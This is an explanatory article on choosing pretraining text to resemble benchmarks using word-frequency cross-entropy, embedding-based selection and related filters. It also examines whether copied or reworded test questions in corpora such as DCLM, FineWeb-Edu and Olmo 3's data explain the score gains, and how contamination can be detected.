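| Random | 11.17 bits | 58.85% | 46.57% |
| DSIR | 11.08 bits | 59.85% | 43.79% |
| UCE-filter | 10.92 bits | 62.49% | 46.22% |

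The UCE-filter's gain of 3.6 pp over random text is much larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.56 pp for random text and 0.26 pp for the filter. On DCLM, the gain was 3.3 pp for a 3.33-billion-parameter model. On FineWeb-Edu, it was 2.7 pp for the smaller model and 1.8 pp for the larger. In all four settings, the filter beat random text on every one of the seven targeted tasks. It also raised their average when the prompt included five worked examples rather than none.

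The benchmarks' gains do not follow their shares of the pooled words. With the smaller model on DCLM, the ARC-Easy score rose by 6.0 pp and the SWAG score by 2.8 pp, although ARC-Easy supplied about one word in ninety and SWAG supplied a third. This may be partly because text selected for one benchmark also helps on others. The tasks also differ in how easily a small model can improve on them.

The average for the untargeted tasks barely changed, but some individual scores changed more. In the same setting, LAMBADA rose by 3.7 pp and BoolQ fell by 4.2 pp, though BoolQ scores varied considerably between seeds. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, so it could hardly reveal any harm or benefit. The average shows that the gains were concentrated on the targeted tasks, but it can miss side effects on individual tasks.

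DSIR did worse partly because it favours short documents. Most words in a typical web page have negative scores, so each additional word tends to lower the total. The DCLM documents DSIR selected averaged roughly 350 tokens, compared with about 1,200 for the random documents, so it needed about 300 million of them to fill its pool. When Kim and colleagues divided the DSIR score by document length, targeted accuracy rose to 62.88%, slightly above the UCE-filter's 62.39% with the same seed. On the untargeted tasks, this version still scored 3.2 percentage points below the filter.

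The UCE-filter has the opposite tendency, selecting documents that average about 1,800 tokens, nearly 50% longer than the random ones. The selected text therefore differs from the random text in document length as well as word frequencies. Longer documents could, for instance, help with LAMBADA, which depends on wider context.

### How much accuracy does one bit bring?

Kim and colleagues also kept 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. The runs on random text serve as the 100% case, because a random sample has practically the same UCE as the full corpus.

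| Share of documents kept | DCLM: UCE | DCLM: targeted accuracy | FineWeb-Edu: UCE | FineWeb-Edu: targeted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.075 bits | 58.85% | 11.245 bits | 59.12% |
| 80% | 10.929 bits | 60.97% | 11.069 bits | 61.09% |
| 60% | 10.871 bits | 61.86% | 10.997 bits | 61.30% |
| 40% | 10.836 bits | 62.17% | 10.944 bits | 61.73% |
| 20% | 10.801 bits | 62.49% | 10.883 bits | 61.85% |

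These UCE values come from samples of each selection and are slightly lower than those from the full text, so only the differences within a column matter. In both corpora, accuracy rises at every step as the UCE falls. In straight-line fits, accuracy rises by about 14 pp for each bit the UCE falls across the five DCLM points, and by about 8 pp per bit for FineWeb-Edu.

A straight line fits the FineWeb-Edu results poorly. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of documents lowered the UCE by 0.18 bits and raised accuracy by 2.0 pp. Cutting further, from 80% of the documents to 20%, lowered the UCE by another 0.19 bits but added only 0.8 pp. There is little evidence that the first cut raised accuracy more because it mainly removed text that is useless for any task, such as lists of product codes. That should also have improved performance on the untargeted tasks, which fell by 0.6 pp on DCLM and rose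 by 0.7 pp on FineWeb-Edu, both within the usual variation between seeds. A general benefit could still exist but be too small to distinguish from that variation.

The slope is steeper between whole corpora than within one. A 3.36-billion-parameter model scored 60.77% on ARC-Easy after training on C4 and 73.65% after training on FineWeb-Edu. The UCE was 0.45 bits lower for FineWeb-Edu, so the score rose about 28 pp for each bit of reduction. At the 14 pp per bit found within DCLM, the lower UCE would account for about 6 of the 13 pp between the two models. It would account for fewer than 4 at the FineWeb-Edu slope. This suggests that at least half the difference comes from other properties of the corpora, such as how clearly their pages explain things or which facts they contain.

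The comparison is rough. The 28 pp per bit is for one task and a larger model, while the smaller slopes are for an average over seven tasks. ARC-Easy scores are also corrected for the length of the answer options in the selection experiments but not in the corpus comparison. Finally, the 28 pp figure averages two very different steps. Between C4 and DCLM, the UCE falls by only 0.10 bits but accuracy rises by 9.4 pp. Between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the UCE falls by 0.35 bits and accuracy rises by 3.5 pp. At 14 pp per bit, the first step would have raised accuracy by only 1.4 pp, so that step alone is strong evidence that word frequencies leave much unexplained.

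In a similar case from the selection experiments, the full DCLM corpus and the 80% selection from FineWeb-Edu have almost the same UCE, 11.075 and 11.069 bits, but the models' accuracies differ by 2.2 pp. Kim and colleagues point out that HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of the words used to compute the UCE but are only two of the seven tasks in the average accuracy. FineWeb-Edu matches the science benchmarks better than DCLM does, and this affects average accuracy much more than it affects the pooled UCE. A slope in pp per bit therefore describes a particular corpus, set of benchmarks and model size, and is not a reliable way to predict scores elsewhere.

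### Are the word frequencies themselves the cause?

The UCE-filter inevitably changes more than word frequencies. When it keeps a page because the page often uses "friction" and "force", it also keeps the page's explanations of friction and its way of phrasing them. A higher score could come from the word frequencies, the explanations or the phrasing. To find out, one could select documents by other kinds of similarity and check whether accuracy still varies with the UCE.

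*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method, called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking). It compares texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. BETR first ranks ten million sampled web documents by their similarity to each benchmark example. A document's score is its best rank across all examples, so a document that closely resembles one question scores higher than one that loosely resembles many. Comparing billions of documents with thousands of questions would take too long, so BETR then trains a fast classifier to recognize high-scoring documents and applies it to the whole collection.

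Kim and colleagues ran BETR on DCLM with the same seven targets. The 1.34-billion-parameter models reached 62.96% on the targeted tasks, slightly above the UCE-filter's 62.49%, although BETR lowered UCE by only 0.09 bits and the filter lowered it by 0.25 bits. DSIR also lowered UCE by 0.09 bits but reached only 59.85%. BETR and DSIR selected from the same corpus and had the same UCE, yet their accuracies differed by 3.1 percentage points, so UCE cannot be the only thing that affects accuracy. At 3.33 billion parameters, the UCE-filter was ahead of BETR by 0.7 percentage points, and on FineWeb-Edu it was ahead at both sizes.

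BETR also harmed the untargeted tasks much more. For the smaller model on DCLM, their average accuracy was 5.2 pp lower than with random text, and their UCE was 0.40 bits higher. This is weaker support for the word-frequency account than it first appears, because BoolQ and SocialIQA supply 81% of the words in the untargeted pool, yet accuracy on them fell by only about 1 pp each. Nearly all of the loss came from LAMBADA, where accuracy dropped from 60.7% to 43.0%.

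The second test keeps the UCE-filter's formula but accounts for word order by using the probability of each word given the two words before it. Most three-word sequences are rare even in a huge corpus, so Kim and colleagues blended these probabilities with those of single words. They trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on the 20% of DCLM that this filter selected and compared it with a UCE-filter model that used the same seed.

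| Selection | Change in UCE from random text | Accuracy, targeted tasks | Accuracy, untargeted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word filter | −0.183 bits | 62.39% | 46.26% |
| UCE-filter | −0.274 bits | 62.39% | 47.11% |
| Random | 0 | 58.26% | 45.97% |

The three-word filter achieved only two-thirds of the UCE reduction but the same targeted accuracy. The exact tie is partly luck, because each method had one seed and the averages typically vary by several tenths of a point. Still, if accuracy depended only on UCE, the three-word filter should have lost about a third of the gain, or 1.4 pp. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from cross-entropy selection in general rather than from single-word counts. BETR's result suggests that even cross-entropy is not essential, since selecting by embeddings did equally well for the smaller model on DCLM.

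Most plausibly, all these methods find documents that resemble the benchmarks in topic and style, and word frequencies are a way to detect them with little compute. Word frequencies may also affect scores directly, because a model gives higher probability to words it has seen often, but selecting whole documents cannot isolate this effect. Kim and colleagues propose doing so with paraphrases, which change a text's words while keeping its content. If scores stayed the same when the training pages or the questions were reworded with less similar vocabulary, the words themselves would matter little.

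### Choosing different targets

Selected text might raise scores simply because it is better text. To test this, Kim and colleagues reran the UCE-filter with BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA as the targets instead of the original seven tasks. On FineWeb-Edu, this change replaced 55% of the documents the filter kept. They then trained 3.33-billion-parameter models on the new selections and tested them on both sets of tasks.

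| Corpus | Tasks targeted by the selection | Accuracy on the original seven | Accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Original seven | 66.26% | 59.44% |
| | Other three | 61.27% | 59.62% |
| | None (random text) | 62.95% | 58.42% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Original seven | 64.64% | 53.91% |
| | Other three | 61.13% | 54.46% |
| | None (random text) | 62.80% | 52.61% |

Selection helped or hurt accuracy on the original seven tasks depending on the target. Selecting text to match the other three tasks lowered accuracy on those seven by 1.7 percentage points in both corpora, so the filter was not merely picking text that is good for everything. Text that resembles one set of benchmarks can be worse than random text for another.

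The results for the other three tasks are less clear. On DCLM, selecting for these tasks raised their scores by 1.2 pp, but selecting for the original seven raised them nearly as much, by 1.0 pp. On FineWeb-Edu, the gains were 1.9 and 1.3 pp. The UCE does not explain why selecting for the original seven helped the other three on DCLM, because the UCE for the untargeted tasks barely changed (11.39 bits for random text and 11.41 after selection). Those values also include CommonsenseQA, which supplies few of the words. The selected documents probably share something else with the three tasks, possibly their length or everyday subject matter.

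In all these cases the developer already knows which words the test uses, so Kim and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit on what matching can achieve, not as evidence of how a model would do on unknown tasks.

### A 30-billion-parameter model

Kim and colleagues also tried the filter when training an in-house model with 30 billion parameters. Pre-training had two stages, and they ran the second stage twice, starting each time from the model produced by the first. One run used about two trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and supervised examples. The other used the same mixture, but with only the web text that the filter selected, and stopped after 200 billion tokens. They tested both models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

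| Training | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | 71.17% | 44.46% |
| Plus two trillion tokens, full mixture | 75.61% | 48.64% |
| Plus 200 billion tokens, filtered web text | 74.28% | 48.81% |

With a tenth of the tokens, the filtered version achieved about 70% of the improvement on MMLU and all of it on MMLU-Pro. Kim and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed, and they caution against drawing conclusions from the filtered version's lead of 0.17 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. They also used the production run's settings for the shorter run without retuning them.

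A more serious limitation is that the comparison doesn't include a run on 200 billion tokens of the unfiltered mixture. Models often improve quickly at the start of a new stage and slowly afterwards, so that amount of unfiltered text might have produced much of the same gain. The experiment shows that the filtered text was good enough for efficient training in this case, but not how much the filter contributed.

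### How benchmark scores shape modern corpora

Kim and colleagues deliberately matched text to benchmarks, and developers of large corpora often do something similar indirectly. They try several ways of filtering web pages, train a small model on each result, test the models on standard benchmarks, and keep the filter whose model scores best. The benchmarks then influence the corpus even if it contains no test questions.

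The DCLM corpus is a clear example of text selected with the help of benchmarks. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that filtering with a trained model was the key to a good training set. It summarizes the quality of the corpus by the 63% that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored on MMLU. The filter is a classifier that learned from examples of good text, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, DCLM's developers chose this combination by repeatedly testing hand-picked candidates against benchmarks.

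The developers of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, worked in a similar way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that guided how they extracted text from web pages, removed duplicates and filtered the content. Hugging Face's web article *FineWeb* explains that they trained small models and compared them on "early-signal" benchmarks, tasks on which even small models show differences. The article describes this as a reasonable proxy for data quality but warns of overfitting to the benchmarks, which means choosing data that improves those scores and little else.

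*GneissWeb* (2025) continues the practice, presenting the evaluations that guided the design of a corpus of about ten trillion tokens. *Fasttext vs BERT* goes further and uses MMLU questions as the examples of good text. It trains two types of classifier to distinguish these questions from ordinary web text, filters web pages with each, and trains a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the pages that score highest.

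BETR explicitly selects training text to match chosen benchmarks, and Mizrahi and colleagues measured the effect. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same lightly filtered web crawl that the DCLM developers had used. They targeted ten standard benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, MMLU, PIQA and SciQ. Average accuracy on these was 63.3% without further filtering, 64.8% with the DCLM filter and 66.5% with BETR. From a large set of smaller models, they estimated that BETR needs about 55% of the computation that the DCLM filter needs to reach the same performance on these benchmarks.

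On 39 other benchmarks, however, the BETR model averaged 44.2%, below the 46.3% for the model trained on DCLM-filtered text. Selecting for a single benchmark had even narrower effects. In a series of shorter training runs, a model trained on text that BETR selected for PIQA scored 82.6% on PIQA but only 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained on text selected for MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 74.1% on PIQA. The best share of text to keep also rose with the amount of computation, from the top 3% for small training runs to an estimated share of about 30% for runs a thousand times larger. Results for small models may therefore overstate how narrowly developers of large models should select text.

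In the same experiments, the DCLM filter raised MMLU by 8.5 pp and ARC-Easy by 3.6 pp over the unfiltered crawl, but left HellaSwag and PIQA practically unchanged. The word counts follow a similar pattern, with DCLM and FineWeb-Edu closer than C4 to the science benchmarks, and C4 the closest of the three to HellaSwag and PIQA. So modern corpora are probably close to standard benchmarks partly by design. Measuring the UCE of each corpus before and after its quality filter would show how much the filter contributes.

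Selecting web pages to match a benchmark can bring a corpus closer to it in vocabulary and subject matter, but the two remain easy to tell apart. Mizrahi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish benchmark examples from ordinary web text, and it was right 99.5% of the time. The embeddings of the pages that BETR ranked highest were only moderately similar to those of the closest benchmark questions, with a similarity of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1.

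## Could copied or reworded test questions explain the match?

A benchmark can resemble a corpus that contains none of its questions. School worksheets and ARC share many words because both cover science for children. But if a worksheet site has also posted ARC questions with their answers, a model trained on the site could remember the answers. This is contamination, and it could explain why lower UCE goes with higher scores. If a corpus had many quiz pages, with both quiz vocabulary and copies of the benchmark's questions, models trained on it would score well even if the vocabulary contributed nothing.

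The copies themselves hardly change the UCE. HellaSwag has about 8.3 million words, so adding the whole benchmark to a corpus of 60 billion tokens would lengthen it by only about 0.02%. If contamination explains the match, it must be because copied questions tend to appear near other text that resembles the benchmark.

### Matching runs of 13 words

Kim and colleagues looked for copied test questions with a method that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. For each item, they took the same text they use for the UCE (passage, question and answer options) and listed every run of 13 words. They counted the item as matched if any run also occurred in a corpus document.

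The magnet question has 20 words including its options, so it contains eight such runs. A page that reproduces all of it will match, but a page with only the question won't, because the question has just eight words. Changing "a wooden spoon" to "a plastic spoon" would also prevent a match, because "wooden" is the tenth word and belongs to all eight runs.

The test can also flag text that reveals no answers. Zhang and colleagues found a stock phrase from a law school admission test, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of", in the Pile, an open collection of training text. The phrase is exactly 13 words long. A match on it suggests that the collection contains questions of this type, but not that it contains any particular question.

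Kim and colleagues searched a sample of each corpus for items from twelve benchmarks. The next table gives the share of items with at least one match, for the three benchmarks with the most matches and two others.

| Benchmark | C4 | OpenWebText | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.14% | 5.35% | 3.07% | 11.25% |
| SciQ | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.64% | 4.91% |
| MMLU | 0.37% | 0.58% | 0.64% | 1.39% |
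| HellaSwag | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

For nine of the twelve benchmarks, the share of matched items was below 0.3% in every sample. BoolQ has the most matches because its encyclopedia-style passages also appear on educational pages. The test gives the model the passage, so having seen it in training does not reveal the yes-or-no answer. The matches in SciQ and MMLU are harder to dismiss because FineWeb-Edu has the most matched items for these benchmarks and produces the highest scores on them.

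Results on SWAG, SocialIQA and LAMBADA are evidence against contamination as the general explanation. At most 0.01% of their items had a match in C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, yet models trained on the corpora with lower UCE scored higher on these benchmarks.

### How much of the corpus did the search cover?

Each sample contained at most one million documents. DCLM documents average about 1,200 tokens, so the 60 billion tokens used to train the largest models in the corpus comparison came from roughly 50 million documents. If a copied question appeared in only one of those documents, a sample of one million would have about a 2% chance of including it. So although only 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items matched in the DCLM sample, about 4% could have been in the training text.

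Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched all 17 terabytes of DCLM for exact strings, rather than a sample, using a compressed index about 45% of the size of the text. They cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred in the corpus. About a third of the 1,000 questions they checked from each of ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge were dirty, as were more than a quarter of those they checked from MMLU. A large majority of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer.

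These results are compatible with the near-zero figures from the samples. A sample of a million documents will usually miss a question that appears on only a few pages. The matching rules also differ. A 50-character match is only about eight or nine words long, and a question can match without its answer options.

The small models were probably trained on few of these copies. Their 60 billion tokens are less than 2% of DCLM, so a question copied once in the whole corpus would most likely be missing from their training text. Training on all of DCLM would include every copy. Contamination is therefore a greater concern for the ARC scores of large models than for the comparison between small ones.

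### Removing the copies and training again

Kim and colleagues also tested whether copied questions explained why text selected with the UCE-filter raised benchmark scores. They first excluded the matched items from the scores, which with DCLM removed 161 of the 36,934 items in the seven targeted benchmarks. The filter's advantage over random text hardly changed, from 4.13 to 4.16 percentage points for the 1.34-billion-parameter model. Only ten of the removed items came from ARC, so this check may have left many copied questions in the scores.

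In a second, more thorough check, the researchers searched all 630 million documents in the DCLM source and removed any that shared a run of 13 words with an item from the twelve benchmarks. This eliminated about 800,000 documents, or 0.13%. They then selected text again and trained new models from scratch.

| Training text | UCE-filter | Random selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.39% | 58.26% | 4.13 pp |
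| Matching documents removed | 62.17% | 58.77% | 3.40 pp |

After the removal, the filter kept 82% of its advantage. Most of the decline came from the model trained on random text, which scored 0.51 pp higher. Losing copies of the questions should not improve a model, so this rise is probably due to chance. Each figure comes from one training run, and scores for random text usually vary by about this much between runs. The UCE of the selected text changed by at most 0.005 bits.

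Long verbatim copies therefore cannot explain most of the gain. Short or reworded questions could have survived the removal, although Kim and colleagues consider contamination ruled out as an explanation. They ran this check only on selection within DCLM and did not retrain the models used to compare whole corpora, so copied questions could still contribute to the differences on SciQ and MMLU.

### Reworded questions in the training data of Olmo 3

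Until 2024, most measures of contamination counted shared strings, and researchers argued mainly about how long the strings should be and how much of an item had to match. More recent work also compares meaning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates, which are texts that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording is different.

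The search had three steps:

1. Take 1% of the pre-training data and all the data from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. Compute an embedding of each piece of text and each test item.
2. For each test item, find the texts with the most similar embeddings in each of the five training datasets.
3. Ask a language model whether each pair is a duplicate, and have a stronger model check the pairs it accepts.

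They labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first model's judgments. The model accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs they considered different, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other.

The search found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection of programming competition problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Filtering out 13-word matches would have removed only 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates. Combining all the methods tested, including those that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Olmo team had described, would still have removed only 10.87% and 0.57%.

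Word matching fails because most of these pairs share a method rather than wording. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function in another programming language with no instructions.

In 63% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems are different but the same algorithm solves both, so they aren't rewordings in the usual sense. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the numbers of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch in a list of integers. Replacing each zero with +1 and each one with −1 turns the first problem into the second. A student who learned the method from the second problem and noticed this connection would get credit for understanding it. So the figures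 of 76% and 100% are evidence of how often the training data cover the required method, and much weaker evidence that test questions leaked.

### How much do the duplicates raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by training Olmo 3 further on duplicates they generated. The largest gain was on the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. They rewrote half of the mysteries, keeping the logic needed to find the murderer, and added solutions written by a stronger model. Accuracy on the other half, for which the model had seen no duplicates, rose from 66.0% to 87.9%. Training on the ordinary texts with the most similar embeddings changed this accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

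They call this shallow generalization, because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is limited. For MuSR, the related benchmark was another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before the training and about the same afterwards. Guessing gives 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the unseen half, but also by 11.7 points on HumanEval, a different set of programming exercises. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

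Another experiment used what the researchers considered a realistic amount of duplication, based on the duplicates found for MBPP. They took half of the MuSR mysteries, rewrote each one four times, and mixed the resulting 500 versions into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the mysteries than models trained without the duplicates. But MBPP's simple exercises are likely to recur more often than most test questions, and the searched text contained no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment doesn't show that real MuSR scores are inflated.

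Training on copied questions may also improve a model's answers to other questions. If it does, leaving the copied questions out of the scores does not remove their full effect. The DCLM retraining experiment avoids this problem for the copies it removed from the training data.

The Olmo 3 search covered none of the twelve benchmarks that Kim and colleagues audited. It covered programming and logic benchmarks, where models write out an answer, while most of the twelve are multiple-choice tests of science or everyday knowledge. Three of the five datasets searched were also used after pre-training, in training that the small base models never went through.

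It is unclear what would count as a semantic duplicate of a factual question. A page stating that magnets attract iron contains all that a model needs to answer the magnet question. If such a page counts as a duplicate, almost every school science question has many duplicates, and contamination becomes hard to distinguish from having learned the subject. Searching all of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu only for reworded questions with the same answer would be more informative about ARC and SciQ.

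### What developers report about secret training data

Outsiders can't search secret training data, so they depend on what the developer reports. Zhang and colleagues found open training data or overlap figures for only nine of 30 models, and for three of those they had to contact the developers first.

The reports also depend on the method. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the procedures developers disclosed for nine releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method described by name looked for matching strings, with run lengths from 10 to 20. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a comparison of meaning but gave no details. A reported overlap of zero therefore means only that a particular string search found no matches.

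Even a careful developer can miss exact copies of test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, although the Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test questions. The team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data were public.

Evaluators can also use questions written after the model's training data were collected. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 solved all ten pre-2021 Codeforces problems and none of the more recent ones, though OpenAI had reported no contamination. Such a gap is suspicious, but newer questions may also be harder or cover other topics. Some benchmark authors keep their questions private or add a unique marker, called a canary string, so that developers can filter the files out of training data.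 The marker doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

### Testing the model itself

A membership test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. The simplest kind measures perplexity, which is usually lower for text the model has trained on. But perplexity is also low for new text that resembles the training data, so the test can mistake resemblance for contamination. A new story in plain English may have a lower perplexity than a chemistry paper the model has seen once.

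In the collections used to evaluate membership tests, the seen and unseen texts often differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. In WikiMIA, for example, the seen texts are older. A test can therefore succeed by picking up signs of date, such as references to recent events, without detecting whether the model has seen a text. It may then fail on a benchmark where seen and unseen questions have the same age and style.

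Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, showed how unstable such methods can be. They mixed seen and unseen texts in proportions from 0% to 100% seen, in steps of five points, and checked whether each method's score rose with the share of seen texts. One older method adjusts perplexity for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Its rank correlation with the true share was 0.997 on a collection of scientific papers but −1.000 on a collection of books, which means it ranked the book mixtures in exactly the reverse order.

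Their own method, the Kernel Divergence Score, compares the model with itself before and after further training on the benchmark. The idea is that this training changes the model's representation of new texts more than that of texts it already knows. It works as follows:

1. Compute the model's embedding z of each benchmark item, and the similarity of every pair of items i and j, Φ(i, j) = exp(−γ‖z(i) − z(j)‖²). The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
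2. Train the model on the benchmark once, and compute the similarities Φ′(i, j) again.
3. Add up the changes over all pairs and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more contamination:

S = −(1/E) Σ |Φ(i, j) ln [Φ(i, j) / Φ′(i, j)]|

Here E is the square root of the sum of all the original similarities. Suppose γ is 1 and the squared distance between two items is 0.5 before the extra training. If it grows to 0.9, the pair contributes exp(−0.5) × 0.4, or about 0.24, to the sum. If it grows only to 0.55, as expected for familiar items, the pair contributes about 0.03. The factor Φ(i, j) gives more weight to pairs that were similar at the start.

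Across three collections, the score's rank correlation with the true share of seen texts averaged 0.990, compared with 0.966 for plain perplexity. In all three, the seen and unseen texts differed in date, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test on six parts of the Pile, using its training texts as seen and its validation texts as unseen. These two sets should come from the same distribution. The correlation averaged 0.944, with a low of 0.891, so the score does not depend only on differences in date.

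The score can rank mixtures by contamination, but it doesn't measure what percentage of a benchmark the model has seen. The controlled tests varied the share of seen texts within one collection at a time. Comparing ARC with HellaSwag is harder because the two differ in length and subject, which could affect how much the embeddings move. The method also requires further training and access to embeddings, so outsiders generally cannot use it on a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

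## Do other measures of similarity predict scores?

Researchers have also tried measures based on sequences of words, on embeddings and on a model's own probabilities. These can capture word order and meaning, which UCE ignores. Like UCE, they work best when the task stays the same and something else changes, such as the corpus or the language. They don't predict well which of two different tasks a model will do better on.

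### Sequences of words

An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words. Bigrams, or pairs, are enough to distinguish "The dog bit the postman" from "The postman bit the dog", because the pair "postman bit" occurs only in the second sentence.

The bigram cross-entropy is the average code length when the code for each word w depends on the word v before it:

H₂(Q, P) = −Σ Q(v, w) log₂ P(w | v)

Q(v, w) is the frequency of the pair in the benchmark, and P(w | v) is how often w follows v in the corpus. Longer n-grams work the same way, with more preceding words.

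In the February version of their study, Chung and Kim gave a theoretical reason for preferring single words. They split the n-gram cross-entropy between a benchmark B and a corpus A into three parts:

n-gram cross-entropy = H(B) + M(B) + D(B, A)

H(B) is the entropy of the benchmark's text when the code can use everything before each word. M(B), which they call "Markov misspecification", is the extra code length from using only the last n − 1 words, even in a code made for the benchmark itself. D(B, A) is the extra code length from using the corpus's n-gram frequencies instead of the benchmark's. They objected that the divergence computed from n-grams combines M and D, so it can be above zero even if the corpus and the benchmark are the same text.

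For example, suppose half the sentences in a benchmark are "iron is magnetic" and the other half are "wood is not". The first two words determine the last, so the last word adds nothing to H(B). A bigram code uses only the word "is", after which "magnetic" and "not" are equally common, so it needs one bit for the last word even if it was made for this benchmark. If "magnetic" and "not" each follow "is" a quarter of the time in some corpus, a bigram code made for that corpus needs two bits. If each follows an eighth of the time, the code needs three bits.

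| Cost of the last word | H(B) | M(B) | D(B, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Second corpus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 bits |

The misspecification depends only on the benchmark, so it is one bit for both corpora and cancels when researchers compare them on that benchmark, just as the benchmark's entropy cancels in a comparison of UCE values. A unigram code is also misspecified. It uses no context, so its misspecification is greater than that of any longer n-gram code, and the formula for UCE includes it in the entropy term H(Q).

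The objection does apply to comparisons between benchmarks, but UCE has the same weakness there. Kim and colleagues dropped the objection in the November version. They now describe the part that depends on the benchmark as a constant, and say they avoid longer n-grams because the counts are sparse.

Sparse counts are a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion different triples, but a corpus of 60 billion words contains fewer than 60 billion, so it must lack nearly all of them. Most of the missing triples are nonsense, but many are sensible, and their probabilities depend on the smoothing method.

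The three-word filter that Kim and colleagues used to select training text shows how much smoothing can matter. It estimates the probability of a word w after a two-word context c as

P(w | c) = (N(c, w) + β π(w)) / (N(c) + β)

where N(c) is how often the context occurs, N(c, w) is how often w follows it, and π(w) is the word's overall frequency. The constant β sets how strongly the estimate leans towards that overall frequency. If a context occurs 20 times, a certain word follows it twice, and the word makes up 0.1% of all text, the estimate is 6.7% with β = 10 but only 0.12% with β = 10,000.

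Kim and colleagues tried four values of β between 10 and 10,000. Even with the largest, the selected text reduced UCE only about three quarters as much as the UCE-filter's did. They attribute the shortfall to sparse counts, but a filter designed to reduce a different quantity would probably reduce UCE by less anyway. The accuracy of the trained models is better evidence, and by that measure the two filters tied on the targeted tasks. Adding word order has not improved the predictions so far. In a separate test of how well each measure ranked the corpora, bigram cross-entropy matched the order of the models' scores on seven of nine benchmarks, and UCE matched it on all nine.

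Another way to deal with sparse counts is to merge them. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) use a fixed formula to assign every pair of words to one of 10,000 bins. They count the pairs in each bin and compute the KL divergence between the two lists of counts. With so few bins, hardly any are empty, but each holds many unrelated pairs.

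### Embeddings and MAUVE

N-grams treat "magnets attract iron" and "a nail sticks to a magnet" as almost entirely different. Embeddings can detect that they are related. To compare two embeddings a and b, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Yauney and colleagues embedded benchmark items and all the documents in C4 and the Pile with a network called Sentence-T5. They recorded each item's similarity to the closest document and its average similarity to the closest 1,000. C4 has about 365 million documents, and comparing a single item with all of them took 74 seconds.

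An exact copy of the item would have a similarity of 1, so the first number can also reveal contamination. In practice, the two versions give nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.95.

MAUVE compares two whole collections instead of looking for the nearest document. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. It groups the embeddings from both collections into clusters and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. It then combines KL divergences between the two sets of shares into a score, which is higher for more similar collections.

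The two approaches can give different results. Suppose every question in a benchmark is about bicycles, but only 1% of a huge corpus is. Almost every question will have a very similar document in the corpus, so its maximum cosine similarity will be high. But MAUVE will be low, because 99% of the corpus is about something else.

### A model's perplexity

A model trained on the corpus has learned about word order, style and facts, so its perplexity on the benchmark reflects more than any count of short sequences does. Yauney and colleagues separately measure the perplexity of the question and the perplexity of the correct answer given the question.

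Perplexity also depends on the model's size and how repetitive the text is, not just on similarity to the corpus. A larger model trained on the same corpus usually has a lower perplexity on the same text. Repetitive text has a low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

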